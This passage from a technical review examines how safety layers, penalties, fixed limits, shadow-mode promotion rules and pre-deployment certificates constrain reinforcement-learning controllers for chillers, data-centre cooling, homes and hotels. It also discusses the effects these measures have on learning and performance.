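Public accounts of such projects focus on production. For instance, TradeArabia's *AI-powered gas turbine controller boosts Dewa power output by 28.9 MW* (2026) covers a controller that Dubai's electricity and water authority developed with Siemens Energy. There are no public figures on how often operators overrode this controller or the one at Big West, or how long each was out of service.

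Human approval takes much less effort when one decision covers a whole production run. At a craft brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, Yokogawa's algorithm planned the temperatures for a fermentation. The brewmaster reviewed the plan, then set the temperatures by hand while checking the beer's aroma and taste. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, as Control Global reports, and the beer met all its quality criteria. This works because beer ferments slowly enough for a person to notice a problem and change the plan, whereas the column in Yokkaichi needed a new decision every 15 minutes.

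## What correcting actions does to learning and performance, 2020 to 2026

A safety layer also affects what a controller learns, because the training data contain only the results of executed actions. Suppose a command has an upper limit of 5, and the layer projects anything higher onto that limit. Proposals of 7 and 9 then both become 5. They produce the same next state and reward, so nothing in the data favours one over the other.

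Correcting actions harms learning most when the best action lies well inside the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and the return is −(a − 3)², where a is the executed action, so the best action is 3. If the controller proposes 9, the plant receives 5 and the return is −4. Proposing 7 or 5.1 gives the same return. Most training methods for continuous commands improve a policy in small steps, and no small change from 9 affects the return. The controller can therefore keep proposing 9 indefinitely, although 3 is safe and better.

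Random exploration helps only if some proposals fall below the limit, which is 5 in this example. If the controller draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2% of them fall below 5, and the controller can learn from these that lower values are better. With a mean of 9, only about 3 in 100,000 proposals fall below 5.

When the controller issues several commands, the layer hides only part of the information. Suppose two commands may add up to at most 5. Projection subtracts half of any excess from each command, so (4, 3) and (5, 4) both become (3, 2). The controller can still learn how best to divide a total of 5 between the commands, but not whether a smaller total would be better.

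### The layer as part of the plant or part of the policy

Many learning algorithms for continuous commands train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, which proposes an action p, and the critic estimates the value Q of an action. Training changes the actor's parameters θ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

gradient = (∂p/∂θ) · (∂Q/∂p)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting a projection into this scheme. In one, the designer treats the layer as part of the plant, so the critic learns the value of the proposed action p and the layer's effect appears only in the data. All proposals above the limit then have the same value, so a perfect critic's gradient ∂Q/∂p is zero there and the actor stops improving.

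An imperfect critic may work better than a perfect one. Suppose the data contain proposals of 4, 5, 7 and 9, with returns of −1, −4, −4 and −4. If the critic fits a straight line to these points, the line slopes down by about 0.46 per unit, even between 7 and 9, where the returns are equal, so training moves the proposals down towards the safe range. With other data, the critic's error could move them away from it.

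Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last step of the policy, as Chen and colleagues did for the simulated heating system in Pittsburgh. The critic then learns the value of the executed action a, and the chain rule adds a factor:

gradient = (∂p/∂θ) · (∂a/∂p) · (∂Q/∂a)

In the example, the critic now has a useful slope. At a = 5 it is −2·(5 − 3) = −4, which correctly favours lower values. But changing a proposal from 9 to 8.9 leaves the executed action at 5, so ∂a/∂p is zero and so is the whole product, whatever the critic has learned. With several commands and one linear limit g·a ≤ C, the factor is

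∂a/∂p = I − g·gᵀ/(g·g)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the gradient that points straight across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it. Where two limits on two commands meet in a corner, nothing remains.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) had already pointed out, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, that a projected policy is generally not optimal if training ignored the projection. According to Krasowski and colleagues' summary of their results, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, needs no change if it records the proposed actions, but policy-gradient methods have to include the projection in the gradient.

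For policies that draw their actions at random, Gros and colleagues found a correct gradient that does not contain the troublesome factor:

gradient = average of A · ∇ log π(p|s)

Here π(p|s) is the probability of proposing p in state s, and A measures how much better the executed action turned out than the policy's average. Some algorithms estimate A from r + γ·V(next state) − V(state), where V is the value of a state. This expression is the same whether the records list the action as p or as a. Markgraf and colleagues use this to prove that, for these algorithms, both ways of including the layer produce identical updates at every step.

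They also prove that the best achievable return is the same under both arrangements for any type of policy. The arrangements differ in whether training reaches that return.

### Penalties for being corrected

When the layer is treated as part of the plant, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, w·‖p − a‖². With w = 0.5 and a corrected action of 5, the penalty is 8 for a proposal of 9 and 2 for a proposal of 7, so the critic can learn that proposals closer to 5 are better. A badly chosen weight reduces performance but not safety, because the layer still corrects every unsafe action. A reward penalty used in place of a safety layer lacks this protection.

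If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not help, because the zero factor cancels the penalty's gradient too. Chen and colleagues therefore added the penalty directly to the training objective. There it moves the proposal from 9 towards 5, but its gradient shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit and cannot move the proposal further inside. The penalty also counts only the current correction.

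Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties. In the earlier chiller example, the layer allows the controller to leave the chiller off at 40°F. Five minutes later the water is at 42.5°F, and the layer has to stop the controller from waiting any longer. The second critic includes the penalty for that later correction in its estimate for waiting at 40°F.

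They tested these methods in four simulations. In two, the task was to balance a pendulum or a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors). In the third, a robot had to get around obstacles. In the fourth, the controller set the power of a building's battery and heat pump to reduce electricity costs while holding the temperature near a setpoint. The table gives average returns for policies without random actions, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result for the best of four penalty weights.

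| Task | Layer in plant | Layer in plant, penalty | Layer in policy | Layer in policy, direct penalty | Layer in policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the layer in the policy did clearly worse in three of the four tasks without a remedy, partly because some training runs never converged, but it did best in three of the four with one. The results varied widely. In the building task, the standard deviation was 8.8 with the layer in the plant and 5.1 for the best method. Picking the best of four weights also makes the remedies look better than they otherwise would. Training with the layer in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, with the largest increase in the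 building task.

In the building, the penalty made the controller avoid corrections but perform its task worse. With the layer in the plant and no penalty, the layer intervened about 17 times per episode. With a penalty weight of 1, it never intervened, but the average return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. For an algorithm with a stochastic policy in the same building, the heaviest penalty cut interventions from 17.5 to 2.2 and slightly improved the return. A low intervention count therefore doesn't by itself show that a controller performs well. In a cooling plant, the most efficient action often lies close to a limit, so a penalty that makes the controller avoid corrections could reduce the energy saving.

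Designers also have to decide whether the penalty grows with the size of the correction. According to Markgraf and colleagues, penalties proportional to the correction often work better than fixed ones, and Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, confirmed this on a real quadrotor. Fixed penalties are hard to set. In a simulated task in which a robot had to reach the right button, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention changed nothing, while at 0.1 the robot neglected its task to avoid interventions.

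### How far a quadrotor resembles a plant

In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and the same invariant set for all three methods. None of the protected controllers broke a limit, while the unprotected ones still did after training converged. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

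One likely reason is that projection skews exploration. It turns every unsafe proposal into an action on the limit, so the controller tries those actions far more often than the ones inside. In the example with a limit of 5, the controller would keep trying 5 under projection but would sometimes try 3 under random replacement. Projection also left the quadrotor close to the edge of its invariant set, where few safe actions remained at the next step. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem with no solution.

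Penalizing controllers for being corrected improved both projection and replacement, and the protected controllers then outperformed the average unprotected one. Results also depended on which action the training data contained. If the policy proposes 7 and the layer executes 5 instead, the data can pair the reward with either number. Recording the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, probably because a random replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have proposed. Some algorithms also assume that all their data come from the current policy, and a corrected action does not.

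Random replacement would be awkward in a plant because a chiller setpoint that jumped to a random safe value after each rejected proposal would disturb the control loops below it and wear the equipment. Taking the replacement action from a fallback controller is more practical. Krasowski and colleagues found that fallback replacement, combined with a penalty, was also among the best methods. They cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which a fallback did better than random replacement.

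The benchmark tasks are much simpler than a plant. The pendulum has two state variables and one command, and the quadrotor has six state variables and two commands. The controller of Luo and colleagues received 50 values and chose 12. The pendulum and quadrotor tasks also reward the controller for staying at a balance point in the middle of the safe region, so safety and performance mostly require the same actions. A cooling plant saves energy by moving towards its limits, which makes it closer to the obstacle task of Markgraf and colleagues. In that task, penalties with the best weight improved the policies without random actions but slightly lowered the return of those with random actions.

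Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often use a simple model and add a disturbance term for everything it leaves out. That works if the disturbance has a known bound. But a sensor that drifts for months or a fouled heat exchanger can exceed any bound engineers set at commissioning. Six of the 47 studies in their survey concern power systems, all tested in simulators, and none concerns a chemical plant.

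### Whether safety has to cost performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reject the common view that a safety layer limits what a controller can learn. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter φ with two properties:

- φ(s, p) is always in the safe action set.
- φ(s, p) = p whenever p is already in the safe action set.

The safe action set here contains every action that is certain to keep the plant inside the largest possible invariant set. A filter that uses this set keeps the plant safe throughout training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return possible behind the filter, the policy and filter together come within ε of the return of the best policy that never breaks a limit.

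The last result holds because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and outputs only safe actions. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best safe return, and it cannot be higher. In the earlier example, the filter allows every action up to 5 and none above it, so the best available action is still 3.

The comparison is with the best safe policy. If the most profitable action were 8, the limit of 5 would still reduce profit, but the filter would not reduce it further. The theorem also does not rule out the vanishing gradients that Markgraf and colleagues observed, because it covers algorithms that are known to converge. The theorem guarantees that an optimum exists, but a gradient method that stays at 9 has not found it.

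A real plant breaks most of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | In a plant |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks only unsafe actions | Margins for model and sensor errors also block safe ones |
| The plant and the reward do not change over time | Equipment fouls and wears, and tariffs change |
| The filter does not change | Staff tighten and relax limits |
| Training starts in a state from which the plant can stay safe | A restart after a fault may begin outside that region |
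| The controller receives the full state | Sensors cover only part of the plant |

Safety margins have the most direct effect on performance. Suppose the true limit is 5, the layer caps the action a at 4 to allow for errors, and the return is −(a − 4.8)². However long it trains, the controller can't do better than −0.64, even though the best action, 4.8, is safe. The overly tight limits that Luo and colleagues later relaxed had a similar effect. In simulation, Eisele and colleagues likewise found that when they trained their filter without the term that keeps its corrections small, it still protected the system but performance fell.

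If a filter is too permissive, the safety part of the theorem no longer holds instead. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed no violations in five training runs per task.

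With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. On the circle task, the filter that simulated a stop also sped up learning, because the car spent less time on attempts in which it would have hit a wall. It made little difference on the goal-reaching task, where the shortest route was often free of obstacles.

That filter relies on a stopped car being safe. A chiller plant has no equally simple safe state, because stopping the chillers lets the water warm up. Training took 100,000 steps for one task and 150,000 for the other, and a controller that acts every five minutes would need almost a year to take 100,000 steps. In that time, a plant goes through every season and probably several changes to its limits. The theorem gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

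### Measuring a correction by the value it loses

Ordinary projection looks for the smallest change to the commands, although a small change to one command can cost more than a large change to another. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, propose measuring the distance by lost value:

minimise (a − p)ᵀ·W·(a − p) over the safe action set, with W = −∇²Q(s, p)

The matrix W describes how sharply the value curves downwards around the proposed action. If p is the best action without limits, the slope of Q there is zero, and for small changes

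Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, p) − ½·(a − p)ᵀ·W·(a − p)

so the action with the smallest weighted distance is also the one that loses the least value.

For example, suppose two commands must again sum to at most 5, and the controller proposes (4, 3). The lost value is 4·(a₁ − 4)² + (a₂ − 3)², so changing the first command loses four times as much value as changing the second by the same amount.

| Method | Executed action | Lost value |
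|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projection | (3, 2) | 5.0 |
| Weighted projection | (3.6, 1.4) | 3.2 |

Both results meet the limit exactly. The weights do not affect safety, because they leave the constraint unchanged and affect only which safe action is chosen. They also remove the dependence on units seen in the simulated data hall, because changing the units scales the curvature by a factor that cancels the change in distance.

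The method is exact only if the value function is quadratic, as it is here. Otherwise, Lin and Xu prove that the weighted action loses at most

L·D³/(3·μ³)

more than the best safe action. L is the fastest rate at which the curvature can change, μ² is the lowest curvature in any direction, and D is the largest weighted distance from the proposal. In the example, W has entries of 8 and 2, so μ² is 2 and D is √10, the weighted distance to the ordinary projection. If L is 0.1 and the curvature never falls below 2, the bound is about 0.37. That is well below the gain of 1.8 over ordinary projection. Above an L of about 0.48, the proof no longer guarantees that weighting helps.

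Obtaining the value function is a harder problem. The filter uses the function's curvature at the proposed action, which is unsafe whenever a correction is needed. If the controller was trained behind a safety layer that counted as part of the plant, a good value function is flat there, with zero curvature across the limit. If the controller was trained without a layer, its values are those expected if later actions also go uncorrected. Lin and Xu learn the value function from recorded runs of the controller that the filter is meant to correct, and add training terms that force the function to curve downwards. These terms make the learned function satisfy the proof's assumptions, but they cannot make it correct where data are missing.

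The weighted filter was tested on a simulated quadrotor flying around obstacles. It followed the intended path more closely than ordinary projection, lost less value according to the learned estimate, and took about as long to compute. The simulation allowed small violations of the safety constraint when necessary, so it did not test the strict guarantee.

A controller that picks from a screened list of candidate actions, like the one in the two commercial buildings, can avoid projection. It chooses the safe action with the highest value. Lin and Xu consider this too slow for systems with many continuous commands, but it is feasible with five minutes between actions.

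### Controllers that come to rely on the layer

A controller trained with a safety layer can be dangerous without it. If the controller learned to propose an action of 9 because the layer always changed it to 5, the plant will receive 9 once the layer is removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention this dependence but consider it harmless as long as the layer stays in place.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation of three agents moving among four obstacles. With the filter removed, a controller trained with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. A controller trained with another algorithm, which favours actions found in its training data, collided in 8.0%. When the researchers increased the number of agents to 16 without further training, both controllers collided in every episode.

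The proposed remedy trains the policy to produce the filter's corrected action. Agents trained this way had no collisions without a filter in the original setting, but still collided in 2% to 13% of episodes with 16 agents. The corrected behaviour was reliable only in conditions similar to those in the data. For a plant, such training is a useful second line of defence, but it does not replace the safety layer.

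Other researchers accept the policy's dependence on its filter and design for it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), using the same filter in training and operation is critical because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections by that filter. Zhang and colleagues likewise let their policy adapt to the filter's interventions, with no safety term in its reward. Oh and colleagues' theorem also requires the same filter in both phases.

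In a plant, the learned controller should therefore stop whenever its safety layer stops. Letting staff bypass the layer while the controller keeps running would be much riskier than the controller's record with the layer suggests. A simple precaution is to log each proposed action next to the executed one. A controller that rarely proposes actions far outside the limits has less potential to cause damage if the layer fails.

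Relaxing a limit can cause a milder version of the same problem. If operators raise the limit from 5 to 8, a controller that has been proposing 9 immediately starts running the plant at 8, although nobody has retrained it and it has no experience of actions above 5. The operators may expect it to increase its actions gradually. Running the new limit in shadow mode first would show which actions would change, and raising it in small steps would let the controller collect data at each level.

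### Reducing the number of interventions

Thumm and colleagues reduce interventions by adding a check of each whole action before it starts. In their simulation of a robot arm working near a person, each action of the learned controller lasts several short time steps. The original safety layer checks only the next step followed by an emergency stop, so it may approve the start of an action and then have to stop the arm partway through. With the added check, if the whole action would probably lead to a stop, the software tries random alternatives or moves the target to a nearby point that passes the check.

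This cut emergency interventions from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that would mean about five interventions a week instead of about seven a day. In a more crowded simulation, moving the target still reduced interventions sharply, but random alternatives worked less well because the software often found none that passed. Thumm and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real arm, where the movements were smoother, but they give no intervention counts for it.

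The earlier check replaces a few abrupt stops with a larger number of small corrections, so the learning problems described above remain. It could still be worthwhile in a plant where a full handover takes a lot of work, as in the two commercial buildings, where staff had to restart the learned controller by hand.

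## Fixed limits and offline training in data centres, homes and hotels, 2021 to 2026

A learned controller can also finish its training in a simulator or on recorded data before it runs any equipment. Two data centre companies have let such controllers run cooling equipment, with little or no mention of separate checks. Researchers working on homes and hotels have relied more on fixed limits that fit in a line of code.

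### One airflow setpoint at Meta

Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outdoor air and add water to it when it is too hot or too dry. The air has to stay between 65°F and 85°F, with a relative humidity between 13% and 80%. Three conventional loops control its temperature, humidity and flow. In a pilot that began in 2021 and Meta described in 2024, a learned controller took over only the airflow setpoint.

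If the fans supply too little air, hot exhaust can flow back into the cold aisle, the space from which the servers draw their air. Meta therefore aimed to save energy and water while limiting the temperature rise in the cold aisle, or keeping the pressure there above that of the hot aisle. It considered learning on the running plant too risky, so it used a physics-based simulator of the building. The software started from recorded situations, simulated different airflow settings, and trained the policy on the settings with the best rewards. The simulator could also produce conditions that were not in the records.

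In one pilot region, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow, so a steady cut of about 7% in airflow would save 20% of the fan energy. The controller may therefore have changed the setpoint only modestly.

Meta reports that temperatures "never went out of spec", but describes neither a check on each proposed setpoint nor a rule for returning control to the conventional logic. Much of the protection comes from how little the controller can change. If the simulator underestimates how much exhaust flows back at one row of servers, the controller may still supply too little air there. The conventional temperature loop might not correct this, because it controls the air before the exhaust mixes in.

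### Learning from records in a Chinese data centre

Other researchers doubted that a simulator could be accurate enough. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely on operating records from a large commercial data centre in China. The controller sets the fan speed and chilled water valve of each air-cooling unit in a server room. For one room with 11 units, the records covered about 20 months, or 180,000 samples.

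According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), records of routine rule-based control cover only a small part of the possible states and actions. A controller that learns from these data can overestimate the value of actions that nobody has tried. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective equal to the squared difference between the controller's action and the recorded one. They also required their model of the room to give consistent results forwards and backwards in time, which helped it predict unfamiliar situations. These measures make extreme actions less likely but do not forbid them.

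The temperature limit is part of the reward. For each cold-aisle sensor, training subtracts a weight multiplied by

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C and 25°C is the limit. The expression is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. The penalty starts below the limit, so the controller has a reason to keep some distance from it. But a large enough energy saving can still outweigh the penalty, as with any limit that exists only in the reward.

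The deployed software filters out faulty sensor data, calculates new commands every five minutes and writes them directly to the cooling units. The only processing described for these commands is averaging the controller's latest output with the previous four. If the output for a fan jumps from 40% to 100% and stays there, the fan receives 52%, 64%, 76%, 88% and then 100%. Averaging smooths out erratic commands, but it also delays the full response to a real emergency by 20 minutes. Zhan and colleagues describe no separate check on whether a command is safe and no automatic return to conventional control, both of which the 2022 system in the two Trane buildings had.

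The data centre's operator also limited the learned controller's authority by introducing it in stages, first on four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. The remaining units stayed under PID control and could respond if the learned controller supplied too little cooling. This protection shrank at each stage and was gone once the learned controller ran every unit.

The controller reduced the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21%. The baseline was two days of PID control in May, while the largest savings came from tests in late October and November, so seasonal differences could have affected the size of the saving. Before-and-after tests in the autumn also showed a clear drop, with no noticeable change in chilled water temperature or pump speed, so the controller probably did save energy.

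### What "no violations" can show

Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation without a violation. By the formula applied earlier to the butadiene column, 2,000 hours are only enough to rule out rates above about one violation every 28 days, with 95% confidence. Showing that violations happen less than once a year would take three years of operation without one.

The figure also combines periods in which the controller had different amounts of authority. In the main comparison, the tests with every unit under learned control lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other. Together, these tests rule out only rates above about one violation every 26 hours. Both calculations assume that violations are equally likely at any time. If most violations would occur during a chiller failure, and no chiller failed during the test, even 2,000 hours provide little evidence.

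A loose limit is easier to stay within. One controller might never let the cold aisle exceed 22.5°C while another reaches 24.9°C, and both would have zero violations of a 25°C limit. Reporting the highest temperature and the time spent within half a degree of the limit would show the difference. The same applies to Meta's temperature range, which is 20°F wide.

Zhan and colleagues ran four units for 14 days with the learned controller and then for 14 days with PID, the conventional controller. Both kept the cold aisle below 25°C, and the learned controller saved energy. Because PID also stayed within the limit, the test does not show that the learned controller was safer, nor how it would handle conditions that neither controller faced.

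A stricter test used a small test room with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a limit of 22°C. The controller of Zhan and colleagues kept to the limit at low, medium and high server loads. Two other learned controllers used less energy at times but broke the limit, so the absence of violations by Zhan and colleagues' controller is more informative here. Raising the weight on its temperature penalty to five or ten times the original value made little difference to energy use and produced no violations. But all these tests lasted only six hours.

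### A minimum setpoint in an occupied house

The number of violations also depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One used reinforcement learning and kept learning during the trial, while the other planned ahead with a model that engineers had fitted in advance. Both chose the heat pump's thermostat setpoint every hour. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C for the rest of the day.

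A fixed rule prevented both controllers from choosing a setpoint below 17°C. The rule only compared the setpoint with 17°C, so it did not depend on the learned model of the house. This was an advantage because the model's estimate of solar heating became negative during the trial, as if sunshine cooled the house. A safety layer that relied on the model's predictions would have had the same error.

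Despite the rule, the occupants reported discomfort three times while the learned controller was running. On two of those occasions, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, one degree above the minimum. The house averaged 18.3°C under this controller, compared with 19.5°C for the occupants' preferred schedule. An ordinary thermostat following that schedule would never have reached the 17°C limit either.

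As an action constraint, the rule also could not keep the rooms above 17°C if the heat pump failed on a cold night.

The learned controller used 20.9% less energy than normal operation after an adjustment for outdoor temperature, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. Adjusting for the cooler rooms as well reduced the saving to 8.0%, so much of the original saving came from keeping the house colder. A higher minimum temperature would have prevented some of the discomfort but reduced the saving. The trials took place in different winters, which adds to the uncertainty.

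Communication and measurement failures interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Such failures can also corrupt the controller's training data. Suppose the controller sends a setpoint of 20°C, but the thermostat never receives it and stays at 18°C. If the log records 20°C anyway, the controller learns that a setpoint of 20°C hardly warms the house. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

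### Valve limits in a hotel

A more elaborate set of fixed rules surrounds the hotel system in Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), *From Data to Valves*. Every five minutes, a learned controller proposes a position for the chilled water valve of each air-conditioning unit. These are the rules:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most 10 percentage points of valve movement per step |
| Hold | Keep a position for three steps and ignore changes below 2% |
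| Promotion from shadow to active mode | After at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%, or by an operator |
| Demotion from active to shadow mode | At a measured violation rate of 60% |
| Permission to write | Only for units that the system's register lists as "live" |

None of these rules contains anything that training can change. With p for the proposed position and b for the last executed one, the rate limit is

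executed position = clip(b + clip(p − b, −10, 10), 0, 100)

where clip replaces a number outside a range with the nearest end of that range. Suppose the valve is 35% open and the controller proposes 80%. The difference is 45 points, which the inner clip reduces to 10, so the executed position is 45%. If the controller keeps proposing 80%, the valve moves to 55%, 65%, 75% and finally 80%.

With the rate limit alone, the valve reaches 80% twenty minutes after its first move. If the hold also applies after every move, this takes an hour. The outer clip matters only if the controller malfunctions. With the valve at 95%, for example, the inner clip would reduce a faulty proposal of 250% to 105%, and the outer clip would reduce that to 100%.

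The formula uses the last executed position, whether the learned controller or the conventional system set it. This prevents a sudden change during a handover. If the conventional system leaves a valve at 60% and the learned controller calculates a target of 20%, its first command is limited to 50%.

The rate limit controls how fast the valve moves but not where it ends up. Ali and colleagues replayed recorded days through an early version of their learning method, and its proposals drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the conventional valve positions. Under the rate limit, the valve could move 90 points in only nine moves. The limit would give staff time to notice, but it would not stop the controller from closing the valve of a hot room, and it would slow the response if the room suddenly needed more cooling.

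The promotion and demotion rules have to detect a controller that keeps choosing the wrong position. The gap between the 40% and 60% thresholds is a form of hysteresis, as in Simplex. A controller with a 50% violation rate would not be promoted, but would stay active if it already had been.

These thresholds suit comfort limits better than they suit hard safety limits. A room could be outside its comfort range more than half the time without triggering demotion. The thresholds may be so high partly because conventional control also often misses the range. In a simulation of a single unit, violations fell from 57.4% under conventional control to 42.3% under the learned controller. If the promotion rule counts violations the same way, the learned controller would narrowly miss promotion.

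Five hours, or 60 steps, is also a short qualifying period. A unit that qualifies between midnight and 5 a.m. has not been tested on a hot afternoon. Ali and colleagues do not explain how the system predicts, in shadow mode, how many violations the proposals would cause. If it uses a learned model, an error in that model could lead the system to promote a poor controller, even though the threshold is fixed.

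The separate write permission protects against errors in the status labels. In tests, 78 of 104 units were labelled active while the software was still withholding their commands. That mismatch was harmless, but the opposite one could let a controller move valves while staff believed it was only in shadow mode. Requiring a second, independent status makes this less likely.

The learned controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units since September 2026. Nobody has measured its effect on comfort or energy use, and the hotel's energy meter was awaiting repair. The controller has generally proposed more cooling in warmer rooms, but for one type of unit its proposals jumped between extremes. Ali and colleagues plan a trial in which the learned controller and conventional control run the units on alternate days. They estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence,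 would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months.

Flaws in their first simulator show why the team moved away from training in simulation. Unlike Meta's physics-based simulator, it predicted a unit's behaviour by looking up similar situations in the records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, so for some units the simulator linked open valves with hot rooms instead of predicting that opening a valve would cool the room. On 26 of 45 units, simulated valve position and energy use moved in opposite directions. The team later corrected the energy calculation, then replaced the simulator with nightly training on recorded data.

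Nightly training creates another problem, because a controller that qualifies for active mode one day may have different weights the next. The new method keeps each updated controller close to the existing one and tests it on data recorded on Sundays before using it. The same fixed rules apply to every version.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer route to active control in liquid-cooled data centres, starting with a safety layer and hardware tests, followed by shadow mode and gradual use in production. The paper's experiments use a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

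Designers can also build a rate limit into the calculation that chooses the action. *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026) does this for fan and compressor speeds, and also limits their range and the supply air temperature. The optimiser can then account for the limits when choosing an action, but a software fault in it could also disable them. It can enforce the speed limits exactly, but relies on a model fitted to data to enforce the temperature limit.

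### Certifying a controller before it runs

None of these fixed limits guarantees a room temperature. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for proving, before deployment, that a trained controller will keep every zone between 20°C and 26°C. The method analyses the controller together with the building. If the proof succeeds, the controller needs no further checking while it runs. The study used a simulation of eight residential zones in Morocco.

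The proof starts from simulated steps for which the next temperature is known. If the building is in a slightly different state from the one in the data, its next temperature can differ by only a limited amount. Ziadi and colleagues calculate this amount as

r = Lz·εz + Lo·εo + Lu·Lπ·εx + Lw·εw

The ε values measure the distance to the nearest simulated step, in zone temperatures, other readings, the full state and disturbances respectively. Lz, Lo, Lu and Lw measure how strongly the next temperature reacts to the current temperatures, the other readings, the controller's setpoints and disturbances. Lπ measures how strongly the controller's setpoints react to a change in the state. The result is

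r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

The certificate requires r to be less than 3°C, half the width of the permitted range. It also requires every temperature in the data to lie at least r inside the range, so between 20.997°C and 25.003°C. Any nearby state would then also lead to a temperature between 20°C and 26°C.

Ziadi and colleagues report a safety margin of 2.003°C, which is 3 minus 0.997. This margin measures how much larger r could be before the first condition failed, not how far the rooms stay from the temperature limits. For the second condition, they cite a year of simulated temperatures that stayed between 20°C and 26°C, which is a looser test than their theorem requires.

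The proof also needs data close to every state inside the permitted range. Ziadi and colleagues use the gaps between neighbouring data points to estimate the distances the proof needs, but this cannot reveal regions with no data. If all the recorded temperatures lay between 22°C and 23°C, with gaps of 0.01°C, a room at 25°C would still be 2°C from the nearest record.

The study uses a distance of 0.0107°C for zone temperatures. Covering a 6°C range that finely takes about 280 values per zone. Eight zones give 280⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, combinations, before counting the weather or the number of occupants. A simulated year has only 52,560 steps, so the certificate can apply at most to states close to those the simulation visited, not to the whole comfort range.

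Ziadi and colleagues calculate an upper bound for Lπ from the controller's neural network. They estimate the other four constants from the largest responses in the simulated data, so a stronger response outside that data would make r too small. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on these estimates and the operating conditions they cover.

The study's main performance figures come from controllers other than the certified one. Under an earlier version, at least one zone was outside the comfort range in 15.4% of steps, compared with 46.6% under simple rules, and energy use was 2.4% lower than under those rules. A controller trained with another algorithm saved 27.6%, but at least one zone was outside the range in 37.8% of steps. For certification, Ziadi and colleagues retrained the earlier version with 99% of the reward weight on comfort, and they give no energy figure for the retrained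 version. Giving energy more weight made the controller react more sharply near the limits, which made certification harder.

A certificate of this kind also applies to only one version of a controller. The hotel system would need a new certificate after each night that training changed the controller. A real building would need one based on its own behaviour, and a change to the equipment could invalidate it. The hotel's rate limit would remain valid after all these changes, but would not keep a room below 26°C.

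## Safety standards and official guidance for learned control, to 2026

An overheated hotel room is uncomfortable, but an overheated chemical reactor can kill people. In hazardous plants, engineers therefore estimate how often an accident would happen and how much each protective measure reduces that rate. They give full credit only to an independent protection layer, which has to meet these conditions:

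- It works whatever the controller does.
- It shares no sensor, logic or actuator with the controller whose failure would disable both.
- Staff can test it.

Suppose a learned controller heats a distillation column by opening a steam valve, and a trip closes the same valve if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, neither the controller nor the trip can cut off the steam. A trip that closes a second valve upstream would still work. A shared pressure sensor is just as dangerous, because if it reads too low, the controller adds steam and the trip does not react. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables several protections at once.

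### Demand rates and integrity levels

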